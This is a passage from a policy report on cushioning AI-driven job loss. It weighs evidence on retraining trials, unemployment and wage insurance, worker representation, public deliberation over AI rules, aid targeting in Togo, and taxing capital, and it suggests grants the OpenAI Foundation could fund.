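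Researchers need to follow everyone offered a place, including those who dropped out or stayed unemployed, for at least two years. Earnings often fall during a course, so a one-year result can make good training look harmful. Two years may still be too short for a long course, and Hyman found that even large gains can disappear within ten years.

The trial also has to be big enough to detect an effect. At Towards Employment, a WorkAdvance provider in Ohio, 698 people took part, and the $1,404 gain in 2018 was too small to distinguish from chance. A trial would have needed roughly 4,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size. Several small pilots in different states could each produce encouraging but inconclusive results, unless they ran the same program and pooled their data.

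Even a large trial can miss harm to other applicants. Suppose a town has 100 vacancies and 200 equally qualified job seekers. A charity trains 100 of them, and employers hire 70 trainees, which leaves 30 jobs for the other 100 job seekers. A trial comparing the two groups would report a gain of 40 percentage points, although no more people have jobs than would have without the training. Jacobs warns that sectoral programs may change who gets the good jobs without creating any more of them.

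Job-search help is especially prone to this problem because it helps people find vacancies without giving them new skills. The federal trial compared people competing in the same local job markets, so some who got staff help may have taken jobs that others would have gotten. Training is more likely to add jobs when employers can't find enough qualified people, as with nurses in many places. Researchers can test for the problem by offering a program to most job seekers in some randomly chosen towns and to none in others. If people without training do worse in the towns with the program than in those without it, some participants got jobs that those people would otherwise have had.

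## Unemployment and wage insurance

Retraining takes months and doesn't always work, so displaced workers also need income. Unemployment insurance replaces part of their pay while they look for work. If their next job pays less, wage insurance makes up part of the difference. That lower pay often costs them more than the months without work.

### What losing a job costs

In 1993, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan published the best-known study of mass layoffs, which followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania. Five or six years after losing their jobs, these workers were still earning about 25% less than they would have otherwise. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that men caught in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings over the long run if national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

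Displaced workers who had held their jobs longest tend to lose the most earnings. *The Simple Analytics of Job Displacement Insurance* (2019) cites surveys of displaced workers who had found new jobs. The average loss was 3.4% for those who had held their old job for one to three years and 10.1% for the next group, which started at four years. LaLonde's *The Case for Wage Insurance* (2007) focuses on long-serving workers.

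The losses last partly because some skills are worth more to one employer than to others. Someone who has spent 15 years learning an insurer's claims system can't take all of that value to a rival. If AI can now process claims, rivals may not pay for those skills at all.

Pay offers also tend to fall the longer someone is out of work. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, use an estimate of about 2.4% per quarter, which would lower the average offer by roughly 9% after a year. They studied Americans who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Workers just under 50 spent 7.2 of the next 16 quarters without work, and those who found a job started on 62% of their old pay. On average, this group earned $68,630 over the four years, compared with the roughly $190,000 they would have earned at their old pay. Time spent in government-funded training explains some of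 the shortfall.

Suppose someone earning $60,000 a year is out of work for 16 weeks and then takes a job at $45,000. They lose about $18,500 in pay during the search and another $15,000 for each year the gap lasts. After about 15 months in the new job, the lower pay has cost them as much as the search did.

### How unemployment insurance works

American employers pay a tax on wages that funds unemployment benefits, and those that lay off more people can face higher rates. States set the rules and pay the benefits, while the federal government covers administration. To qualify, people must have earned enough recently, be able and available to work, and be looking for a job. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026), states usually deny benefits to people who quit without good cause or lost their jobs through misconduct. Self-employed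 people generally don't qualify.

New graduates rarely qualify for unemployment insurance because they haven't earned enough, and those who have never been hired can't claim for losing a job. This is a serious gap, since the clearest sign of harm from AI so far is that employers are hiring fewer young people.

Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites a 2022 government finding that almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied for benefits. Some were confused about the rules, and others gave up on a complicated application. Some of these people would have been refused, since "potentially eligible" is a loose category. The share of unemployed people who receive benefits also varies widely between states, and is below 9% in the lowest, according to NELP's *Boosting Economic Resilience*.

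Unemployment benefits replace about half of previous pay, up to a maximum that can be very low. According to the U.S. Department of Labor (2026), the average payment was $492 a week in the year to July 2026. A worker who had earned $60,000 a year, or $1,154 a week, would receive $577 a week at a 50% rate. In Alabama, the same worker would get the state's maximum of $275, or 24% of their old pay. Alabama normally stops payments after 14 weeks, which would limit the total to $3,850.

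Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, but CBPP's *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* lists 16 with a lower limit. About 36% of recipients use up their benefits. A federal-state program can add 13 to 20 weeks when unemployment is high, but its triggers work so badly that Congress has passed temporary extensions nine times. The triggers are especially ill-suited to job losses from AI, which could eliminate one occupation without raising a state's unemployment rate very much.

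### Cutting hours instead of jobs

Unemployment insurance can also help prevent layoffs through short-time compensation, or work sharing, which pays people part of a normal benefit when their employer cuts their hours.

Suppose five people earn $1,000 a week each, and their employer needs a fifth less work. It could lay off one person, who would receive perhaps $500 a week in benefits. If it cut everyone to four days instead, each worker would lose $200 in pay and receive a fifth of the normal benefit, or $100. All five would keep their jobs on $900 a week, and the state would still pay $500 in total.

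Germany's Kurzarbeit scheme is the usual evidence for the idea. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* credits it with helping Germany avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. German output fell by about 5% in 2009, yet unemployment barely rose. However, Kurzarbeit was only part of the reason, because many German firms also let employees use up overtime they had banked during the boom.

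American employers have made less use of short-time compensation, partly because many don't know about it. Evermore (2026) argues in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* that the program could have brought many people back to their old jobs part-time during the pandemic if employers had known about it and used it fully.

Short-time compensation works best when the lost work is likely to return. If software has permanently taken over a fifth of an office's work, subsidizing shorter hours mostly postpones the layoff, though employees could use the free day to train or look for another job. In a recession, an employer may not know whether it is facing a temporary slump or a permanent change. AI Frontiers mentions research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. If so, short-time compensation might save some jobs that employers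 would otherwise automate during the slump, but it would also prolong others that are going to disappear anyway.

### What a foundation can do about a public program

The OpenAI Foundation can't set benefit levels, and it can't afford to pay benefits itself. States paid $34.4 billion in benefits in 2025, so the whole $250 million pledge would have covered less than three days of those payments.

Helping people claim unemployment benefits would go much further. The average recipient got about $6,500 in 2025. Suppose a legal aid group spends $200 per person helping laid-off workers apply, and one in five receives benefits they would otherwise have missed. The group would spend $1,000 for each extra successful claim, and a household would receive about $6,500. Employers' taxes would still fund the benefits, and people who need help applying may have smaller claims than average. But even if their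 claims were half the average, a household would receive about $3,250 for every $1,000 the group spent.

Publicity may not be enough to get more workers to use wage insurance. Hyman and colleagues describe a German experiment in which telling older workers about a wage insurance scheme made more of them aware of it, but very few more used it. A better test would randomly assign laid-off workers to get a letter, a phone call or someone who completes the application with them, then compare how many in each group get paid. The same approach could show whether contacting employers before they announce layoffs leads more of them to cut hours instead.

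The Foundation could also pay for pilots that a legislature would hesitate to fund, such as benefits for freelancers or new graduates. It should agree with the state beforehand on what result would justify continuing the benefit with public money, because otherwise it will probably end when the grant does.

### How wage insurance works

If a displaced worker's pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000, wage insurance that covers half the $15,000 gap pays them $7,500 a year, which brings their income to $52,500. If they then get a raise to $50,000, the payment falls to $5,000, so they keep only half of the raise while the insurance lasts.

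The main American example was Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance, which began in 2009 as part of the trade program covered earlier. It was for workers aged 50 or over whom the government had certified as displaced by trade. It covered half the gap between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years, but paid no more than $10,000 in total and nothing to anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000. Between 2009 and 2021, more than 30,000 people received an average of about $5,600.

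In the example, the worker would receive $7,500 in the first year and $2,500 in the second, reaching the cap after 16 months. After that, they would live on $45,000 a year. In practice, 85% of recipients never reached the cap.

Under the $50,000 limit, someone who had earned $60,000 could collect the full $10,000 over two years if their new job paid $50,000, but nothing if it paid $50,001. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people kept their pay just below the limit. An accountant whose pay fell from $120,000 to $70,000 would also have received nothing, so a scheme for office workers displaced by AI would need a higher limit or none.

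People could combine the scheme with the trade program's training, but the state deducted any extended unemployment benefits from the $10,000 maximum. Virginia Works' *Quick Overview Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance (RTAA)* (2024) gives the example of someone who received $7,560 in these benefits while studying and could then claim at most $2,440 in wage insurance. The scheme closed to newly displaced workers in July 2022, when the government stopped certifying trade layoffs.

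### Did it get people back to work?

Hyman and colleagues used the scheme's age limit of 50 to measure its effect. Workers aged 49 and 51 are otherwise much alike, so a sudden jump in employment at 50 would suggest that wage insurance was responsible. The researchers linked records of trade layoffs to the earnings of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms.

Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To separate the two effects, the researchers looked at workers whose firms had applied to the trade program and been refused, and who therefore had the same access to disability insurance but no wage insurance. Two years after the layoff, their employment dropped by 7.7 percentage points at age 50, while employment among workers in the program rose by 8.8 points. The difference, about 16 points, is the estimated effect of wage insurance.

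The scheme raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. The effect disappeared after four years, by which time many of the younger workers had also found jobs. Eligible workers still earned $18,260 (27%) more over those four years, not counting the insurance payments. They found work about three months sooner, and their starting pay was no lower.

About half of the estimated effect on employment at two years comes from the adjustment for disability insurance, so its size depends on whether the refused workers were a fair comparison. Hyman and colleagues checked this at age 55, when disability rules loosen again but wage insurance doesn't change, and found no similar gain. Their earnings estimate also varies from about $12,000 to $22,000 depending on which layoffs they include. Even $12,000 would be a very good result for a scheme this cheap.

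The program also paid for itself. Hyman and colleagues estimate that it brought the government about $10,800 per eligible worker in higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. Payments and administration cost only about $3,100 for each eligible worker, because many never claimed.

The saving would probably be smaller outside the trade program. Slightly over half of it came from lower spending on unemployment benefits, which could last for years under that program. Ordinary benefits usually stop after two quarters, and workers without wage insurance were out of work for almost six on average, so getting them back to work a quarter sooner would often save nothing in benefits. But the extra tax revenue alone, about $5,000 per worker, would still have exceeded the cost.

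Earlier schemes in Canada and Germany had much less effect, possibly because of their rules. The Canadian trial required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, which many couldn't do. More than 40% of the eligible American workers who found jobs took longer than that. The German scheme required people to apply before starting work, so anyone who learned about it in their first week of work was too late.

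### Cheap labor and windfalls

Wage insurance might lead workers to settle for worse jobs, and employers might offer less if they know the government will make up the difference. In the American scheme, workers didn't end up in lower-paid jobs, apparently because shorter job searches offset the effect of being less choosy. Employers had little chance to exploit the scheme, since fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible and the government paid them without involving the employer.

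Employers would be more likely to know about a national scheme. *Wage Insurance* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, warns that employers might lower their offers if they knew that some applicants would receive a subsidy. Paying workers directly still helps, because employers can't easily tell who qualifies. Covering only half the gap between a worker's old and new wages gives workers a reason to hold out for better pay, and a two-year limit prevents the subsidy from supporting low wages permanently.

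A New York State Assembly bill introduced in February, *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would weaken that incentive by paying the whole gap for up to 104 weeks, with a $10,000 cap. While the payments lasted, someone who used to earn $60,000 would have the same income from a $45,000 job as from a $55,000 one. At $45,000, they would reach the cap in about eight months.

Wage insurance also pays people who would have taken the same job anyway. About 80% of the workers just under 50 found work within four years without it, and eligibility didn't noticeably raise that share, so most of the money went to people who would have found work eventually. But they returned to work three months earlier, and that gain was large enough to cover these payments too.

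A scheme can limit the waste by rewarding people for finding work quickly. In the American scheme, the two-year payment period began when someone found a job or used up their ordinary unemployment benefits, whichever came first, so people who took longer to find work could lose payments. Requiring several years in the old job would also direct more money to the people who lose most.

Many countries use severance pay instead of wage insurance, as Parsons points out in *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?* (2023). A fixed payment based on years of service doesn't encourage anyone to take a low-paid job, but it gives the same amount to someone who moves straight into a better one. Wage insurance would pay that person nothing.

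### Proving that AI took the job

The New York bill covers only people who lost their jobs "in whole or in substantial part" because of AI or automation. The state's labor commissioner would decide who qualifies using employer records, the worker's testimony, labor market data or other reliable evidence. The commissioner couldn't refuse a claim solely because the employer wouldn't supply documents. That is a sensible protection, but the cause of a job loss could still be hard to establish. If a firm lost a client, bought new software and cut ten jobs in the same month, even its managers might not know how many of the cuts were due to AI.

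New Jersey lawmakers have proposed a similar test for a different benefit. People displaced by AI would get an extra 26 weeks of unemployment insurance, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. Two workers who lost the same kind of job could receive very different support because only one employer mentioned AI in its layoff notice.

Such a test went badly wrong during the pandemic. Several states asked people who claimed a special benefit whether COVID-19 had put them out of work, but they asked only once. The Department of Labor later said the states needed a reason for every week claimed. According to Evermore, states then had to contact everyone who had received the benefit that year and treat those who didn't reply as overpaid, even if they had never received the question.

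A legislature can control the cost of wage insurance without asking why the job disappeared. It could require three years in the old job and a pay cut of at least 10%, both of which states could check mostly from wage records. Supporters of a narrow scheme can still argue that it costs less and may be easier to pass. If a fifth of the 5.3 million people who received unemployment benefits in 2025 had qualified for an average of $5,600, the broader scheme would have cost about $6 billion, or 17% of what states spent on unemployment benefits. Higher tax revenue would recover some of that money.

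In October 2026, four Democratic senators introduced a federal bill that would strengthen unemployment insurance more generally by setting minimum standards for benefits and covering more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The longer benefits would help in a deep recession, but not if AI displaced people in a few occupations while overall unemployment stayed low.

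### A trial for office workers

No one has shown that wage insurance works for a 35-year-old programmer or a well-paid accountant. The American evidence comes from people around 50 who lost their jobs because of trade, many of them with little education. RAISE US's planned trials could test it on other workers if they offer it soon after the layoff. A trial that enrolled people only after they had accepted a job would miss the main benefit, which is that workers search harder and return to work sooner.

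Such a trial needn't be expensive. If researchers randomly offered wage insurance to half of about 1,200 displaced workers, they would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an 8-percentage-point rise in employment. The payments would cost about $1.8 million at the old scheme's average of about $3,000 per eligible worker. Higher limits for office workers would raise that cost, and detecting a 4-point rise would take about four times as many people.

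The trial couldn't show whether employers would lower their pay offers under a national scheme. To find out, a funder would have to compare wages in towns with and without the insurance, as with job-search help. Any savings from either kind of trial would go to governments, through higher tax revenue and lower spending on benefits, rather than to the Foundation. The Foundation could reasonably pay for the first trial, but if the results are good, states should pay for the insurance.

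## Worker influence, public services and poorer countries

Wage insurance helps people after an employer has decided how to use AI. Siddarth and Zaremba also want workers to have a say in that decision, because "the goal is more than reemployment". They want citizens to have a voice in the institutions that shape the economy, and governments to be able to run the programs they create. They think research on how AI can help people is especially urgent in low- and middle-income countries.

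### Contracts, works councils and board seats

Workers in the United States get a formal say over AI mostly through union contracts, and a few recent ones restrict it directly. A memorandum at Eastern Illinois University bars layoffs of union-represented staff "as a direct result" of generative AI, according to AFT (2026), a teachers' union. A new contract at a Washington, D.C., bookstore goes further and bars AI from replacing any human labor, but it covers only seven people, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*.

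The Illinois clause has the same weakness as benefits that depend on proving AI took a job, because a university could blame layoffs on falling enrollment. The bookstore's wording is harder to get around, but a small shop probably gave up little by agreeing to it, and larger employers may resist more. Public sector unions in Ontario are asking for AI protections, and a recent arbitration ruling there showed employers' opposition, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

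The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, part of a series with the AFL-CIO union federation's technology institute, argues that Congress should make collective bargaining easier. Union contracts cover about 6% of American private-sector workers, compared with about 52% of workers in Germany, according to Jäger and Schoefer's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026).

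German workers have two other forms of influence. In any workplace with at least five employees, they can elect a works council, which shares decisions on working hours, leave, monitoring and dismissal procedures. An employer would generally need the council's agreement to use software that tracks how fast people type. Works councils cover about 40% of German workers. In larger companies, workers also elect members of the supervisory board, which appoints the executives. Worker representatives fill a third of the seats in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half in bigger ones, where shareholders still have the tie-breaking vote. These representatives may hear about an automation plan early, but they can't stop it alone.

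### The Kaiser Permanente agreement

The most detailed recent American agreement is at Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit health care organization with more than 240,000 employees. It settled terms on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions in August 2025. The full contracts took longer, requiring nearly 11 months of talks and two strikes, one lasting five weeks. Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) announced in April that members had approved 52 agreements covering more than 61,000 employees.

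The table sets out the main terms of Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025).

| Subject | What workers get | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| National projects | A task force of five union and five management members discusses AI projects that affect two or more of Kaiser's regional markets | It can recommend changes but can't veto a project |
| Ideas from staff | Existing teams of frontline workers and managers get training and a way to propose uses of AI | The agreement sets no budget for their ideas |
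| Monitoring | Kaiser must tell the union about new AI that tracks productivity or performance | Disputes go through local contracts only |
| Patient care | AI should complement clinical judgment, and people should be able to intervene | Only "as appropriate" |

The two sides disagreed most about when workers should get involved. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, observed the group that negotiated these terms. The unions wanted to take part from the moment managers defined the problem for AI to solve. Management worried about confidentiality and pointed out that many people at Kaiser make decisions about technology. Under the final wording, workers' input "may include" identifying problems, and the task force has to work out how. Timing matters because once a hospital has signed a five-year software contract, nurses can influence little beyond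 the training.

Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark, but this judgment isn't entirely detached, since Kochan had presented both sides with a plan for involving workers before the talks. Their report covers the negotiation rather than its effects. The task force was due within 120 days of ratification, or by about mid-August 2026, so there has been little time for results. Other employers may also find the model hard to copy, because Kaiser and its unions had worked in a formal partnership for 29 years.

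Kaiser has its own reasons to involve the unions. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* notes that frontline workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew reassured them. That could make good tools easier to introduce, but it could also lead the representatives to promote decisions that managers have already made.

A grant could help find out which happens. Kaiser has more than 3,500 frontline teams, and Kochan and colleagues suggest training some union members to advise colleagues on AI. The Foundation could pay for advisers in 300 randomly chosen teams and compare them with 300 others. At $10,000 per team, the advisers would cost $3 million. Success would mean fewer abandoned tools, fewer mistakes and less staff turnover. To show that workers had influence, there would also need to be a record of projects that managers changed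 or stopped because of what workers told them.

### What worker directors have changed

The best evidence on board seats for workers comes from a change in German law. Until 1994, stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. The government then dropped the rule for corporations founded after August 10 of that year, unless they had at least 500 employees, but kept it for older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares firms founded just before and just after the change.

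They found no effect on wages, on inequality within firms or on labor's share of revenue. The estimates were precise enough to rule out wage gains above about 4%, whereas American studies usually find that union members earn 10% to 20% more than similar workers. The seats could still raise wages by up to about 4%, which would be about $2,000 a year for someone earning $50,000.

Firms with worker directors had 40% to 50% more long-term capital, contrary to critics' predictions that such directors would deter investment. Jäger and Schoefer are more cautious in their 2026 summary, saying that capital intensity was slightly higher, if anything.

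In Finland, a 1991 law gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Wages rose slightly, and productivity rose more. Finnish firms and workers negotiate the form of representation, and they often choose information sharing rather than voting. Jäger and Schoefer think this softer design may explain the gains. They also studied ten reforms across 14 European countries and found no clear effect on national wages or growth, though estimates for whole countries are imprecise.

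Worker directors may have small effects because shareholders can outvote them and because many European employers already consult their staff informally. Informal consultation is less common in the United States, so board seats might matter more there. But a recent French study found similarly small effects, even though French labor relations are much more hostile than German ones.

None of these results is about AI. Even if worker directors don't change pay, they could persuade a company to retrain its clerks instead of laying them off. The Foundation can't give American workers board seats, but it could pay researchers to survey AI use at German companies with slightly fewer and slightly more than 500 employees. Companies don't seem to stay below 500 to avoid the rule, which makes the comparison fairer. The survey could show whether companies with worker directors introduce AI differently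 and what happens to the people whose tasks it takes over.

### Asking the public

Siddarth worked to increase citizens' influence over AI before she co-signed the pledge. She and Saffron Huang founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that seeks ways to give ordinary people a say in how companies build technologies like AI, according to TIME. Fast Forward's *Divya Siddarth is Shaping AI With Global Input* (2025) describes its Alignment Assemblies and Global Dialogues, which have gathered views from thousands of people around the world. In 2023, when OpenAI was funding experiments in democratic input, the two founders spoke at one of the company's events.

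Their best-documented experiment, reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), let the public write rules for a chatbot. The 1,002 participants were American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Each person voted on at least 30 short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training couldn't put into effect, leaving 275 statements.

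The researchers then looked for statements that had support across different groups. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.77. If everyone in one group agreed but only 60% of the other did, the score was 0.60, even though average support was 80%. The cutoff was about 0.72, so a large majority could not easily impose a rule that a minority disliked.

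The surviving statements contained 95 distinct ideas, and the researchers trained a language model to follow them. The model showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and did equally well on language and math. But the researchers could not directly measure how faithfully it followed the public's rules.

The practical result was small. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added one principle from the exercise to Claude's rules, an instruction to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were unchanged from 2023. That one addition may understate the public's influence, because some of their ideas probably overlapped with rules Anthropic already had. But the company alone decided what to adopt. It later wrote a new constitution with help from outside experts in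 fields such as law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

People can vote on statements without hearing the other side. Taiwan tried a more demanding method in March 2024, when its Ministry of Digital Affairs sent 200,000 random text messages inviting people to an online assembly on AI and false information. The ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports 1,760 valid responses, from which the organizers chose participants to match the population. In the assembly, 447 people discussed the subject in 44 small groups. Fewer than 1% of those invited had given valid responses, so the participants may have cared more about the subject than most people do, whatever their age or region.

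The assembly discussed tougher rules for large platforms, and Taiwan's cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill with such rules less than seven weeks later. Taiwan fined Meta NT$16 million, or about US$533,000, under the resulting law in 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025). It is unclear how much the citizens influenced the law. The ministry said only that their views would "correspond to" the bill. Taiwan's Ministry of Justice traces the government's anti-fraud strategy to July 2022, so much of the law may already have been in preparation.

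A survey is a simpler way to find out what people worry about. Anthropic (2026) found that 64% of nearly 52,000 Americans feared that AI would cause job losses. A panel is more useful for choosing between options, such as whether wage insurance should pay many people a little or a few people more. Paying 450 participants $200 each would cost $90,000, plus staff and research. The Foundation should fund panels only where an official has agreed beforehand to answer each recommendation in public. A panel would succeed if it changed a decision, as shown by a record of what officials had planned before they heard from it. The Foundation could apply the same test to the comments it invited in May by publishing a summary of them and naming any grant they influenced.

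### When US unemployment offices broke down

A government may design a generous benefit but be unable to deliver it. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed workplaces, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and created a new benefit for self-employed people. New claims rose from about 200,000 a week to around six million within a month. State websites crashed, phone lines jammed and many people waited weeks or months for money. New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's system still used it.

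The old computers also influenced the policy. Congress could have replaced a percentage of each person's pay, but many states couldn't have reprogrammed their systems quickly enough, so everyone got the same extra $600 a week. Someone who had earned $400 a week and qualified for a normal benefit of $200 received $800, twice their old pay. Someone who had earned $2,000 and qualified for $500 received $1,100, or 55%. Rushed identity checks also let criminals claim benefits. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, later estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion across the pandemic programs. The money still kept millions of households afloat, but the people who waited longest for it often had the least savings.

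Suppose an office can process 10,000 claims a week and receives 100,000 a week for four weeks. It ends the month with a backlog of 360,000 claims, which would take 36 weeks to clear even if nobody else applied. If software could safely approve 80% of claims, staff would have only 20,000 a week to review. The backlog would then be 40,000, which they could clear in four weeks. Doing this safely is hard, because software that approves claims quickly can let through many fraudulent ones, while software that is too suspicious can cut off large numbers of honest people.

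No foundation grant could rebuild every state's unemployment system. Florida's unemployment website cost about $77 million, almost a third of the Foundation's pledge, and it still failed in 2020. A smaller grant could pay for software that several states share, or for a state to test its system before a recession by sending it ten times the normal number of claims. The Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation are offering cities grants of up to $2 million each, which might be enough for such a test. Success would mean that more eligible people got their first payment within three weeks, with no rise in fraud or wrongful refusals.

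### Finding the poorest people in Togo

More than half of Togo's population lives below the international poverty line, and in 2020 the country had no register of household incomes. Yet it built a cash aid program, Novissi, in a few weeks, according to J-PAL's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Togo's Emergency Cash Transfer*. People applied by mobile phone and received about $10 every two weeks the same way. The first payments went mainly to informal workers around the capital.

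*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers helped Togo's government extend the program to poorer rural areas. They used wealth estimates from satellite images to pick the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. They then surveyed a sample of phone users about their living conditions and trained a model to find patterns in phone records associated with poverty. The model scored the other applicants, and the program paid those it rated poorest.

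There was enough money for 29% of people in these areas. The table shows how many of the poorest 29% each method would have reached.

| Method | Share of the poorest 29% reached |
|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 47% |
| Poorest occupations | 41% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 39% |
| Poorest cantons | 33% |
| Random choice | 30% |
| Novissi's original rule, based on informal work | 22% |

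The model did better than anything else Togo could have used at the time, but it still missed 53% of the poorest people. Many of the people paid by mistake were probably poor too, so the errors were less wasteful than they look. Aiken and colleagues also had to estimate poverty, because they surveyed people by phone and couldn't measure consumption that way.

An up-to-date household register might have worked better. In a simulated national program, the phone model reached 50% of the poorest people, compared with 54% to 63% for methods that rely on such a register. The model's precision also fell by 10% to 14% when its training or the phone records were about 18 months old, which removed most of its advantage over choosing by area. About 15% of households had no phone, according to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, so even an improved model would have missed them.

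Paying everyone would have avoided these mistakes, but $4 million split among the 154,238 people who registered comes to $26 each. Paying only 29% of them would have provided about $89 each. Targeting is therefore most useful when money is very short. A grant could pay for a yearly survey to retrain the model, staff to register people without phones, and an appeals process for people the model wrongly rejects. The program would succeed if it reached more of the poorest households, including those without phones, than a simple rule based on where people live.

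### Different risks in poorer countries

AI threatens a smaller share of jobs in poorer countries, where more people farm, trade in markets or do other physical work. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income ones. The International Labour Organization (ILO)'s 2025 figures, which define exposure differently and cover only generative AI, were 34% for high-income countries and 11% for low-income ones. This gap also means that fewer workers in poorer countries can use AI to do their jobs better. The ILO and the World Bank found in 2024 that poor digital access could block the benefits in nearly half of the Latin American jobs that AI might improve.

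National averages obscure how much some places depend on office work for foreign clients. The Philippines has roughly 1.8 million people in call centers and other outsourced services. If an American insurer replaced half of its Manila call center with AI, the insurer and its AI supplier would get most of the savings, while the Philippines would lose wages, tax revenue and export income. These losses would not appear in American job statistics. Most workers in low-income countries also have no unemployment insurance, so the pledge's transition measures would often have no existing program to build on.

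A grant could pay for a quarterly survey of hiring, lost contracts and AI use at outsourcing firms in the Philippines, India and Kenya. It would succeed if governments saw a fall in hiring early enough to help people before mass layoffs began.

The possible gains are also different in low-income countries, which have about a tenth as many doctors per person as rich ones, and where advice on law or business can be just as scarce. Siddarth and Zaremba hope AI could be "a genuine equalizer" for people who have never had access to such experts. An AI adviser slightly worse than a good doctor may be extremely useful to someone a day's walk from a clinic, even if it is no use to someone in Boston.

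A trial in Kenya suggests that this won't happen automatically. Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly gave 640 small business owners either a standard business guide or an AI mentor, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that answered questions over WhatsApp. After five months, the mentor made no difference on average. Owners already doing well improved their results by about 15%, but those doing badly ended up about 8% worse off. Both groups asked for advice, and the researchers think the struggling owners did worse because they asked about harder problems.

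The models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 and may answer hard questions better. But a shopkeeper with little cash can still lose money by following sensible advice, for example by borrowing for an advertising campaign that fails. The Foundation could repeat the trial with current models in several countries and add a third group that gets both the AI and occasional calls from a human adviser. It should judge the service by the profits of the owners who started with the least, because usage and average profits could rise while the people it most wants to help fell further behind.

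## Ways of sharing AI's economic gains

Retraining, unemployment benefits and wage insurance all assume that most people will keep living mainly on wages. Retraining helps only if an employer wants the skills it teaches. Payroll taxes fund unemployment benefits, so the money would shrink just as more people needed it. Wage insurance pays nothing to someone who can't find a job. If the labor share fell from 60% to 45%, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, many households would need an income from something other than work.

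The richest tenth of American households own almost nine-tenths of household-owned stock, so money that moves from wages to profits mostly goes to people who are already well off. Siddarth and Zaremba want to give everyone "durable stakes in the systems creating value". They separate raising the money from paying it out, which is sensible because almost any source can pay for almost any benefit. For example, a government could use a tax on AI profits to fund schools, or a sales tax to pay everyone a dividend.

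### Taxing capital and economic rent

Payroll and personal income taxes bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. The government collects about $14,000 a year in taxes on a single person's $60,000 salary, including the employer's share of payroll tax. Suppose the employer replaces this worker with software that costs $20,000, saving about $45,000. If it keeps the saving as profit, the 21% corporate tax raises about $9,400, a third less than before. If competition forces it to pass the saving on to customers, the government gets none of it. The software company and the employer's shareholders may owe some tax too, but retirement accounts, charities and foreigners own most US stock and pay little tax on it.

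Governments could cut payroll taxes and raise taxes on profits, dividends and capital gains. This would protect revenue if workers' share of national income fell. It would also stop rewarding employers for automating work that people do just as well. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labor at roughly 25% to 34% but equipment and software at only about 5%. A gap that large can make a machine cheaper for an employer even when it does the job slightly worse.

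Taxing capital can lead companies to build their next data centers abroad, or investors not to build them at all. Wages tend to fall when there are fewer machines per worker. How much this matters depends on which returns the government taxes. Suppose a company spends $100 on servers and gets back $105 a year later, just enough to satisfy its investors. If it can deduct the full cost at once from a 25% tax, it saves $25 immediately and puts in only $75 of its own money. It keeps $78.75 after tax, which is still a 5% return, so it buys the servers. If the servers instead bring in $200 because the company has no serious rivals, it keeps $150, and the government collects $50 after giving up $25. The tax therefore takes a share of economic rent, the return beyond what investors require, without discouraging ordinary investment.

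Under a 2025 law, American companies can already deduct the full cost of most equipment immediately, though not the cost of most buildings. The deduction makes a higher corporate tax rate less harmful to investment than it used to be.

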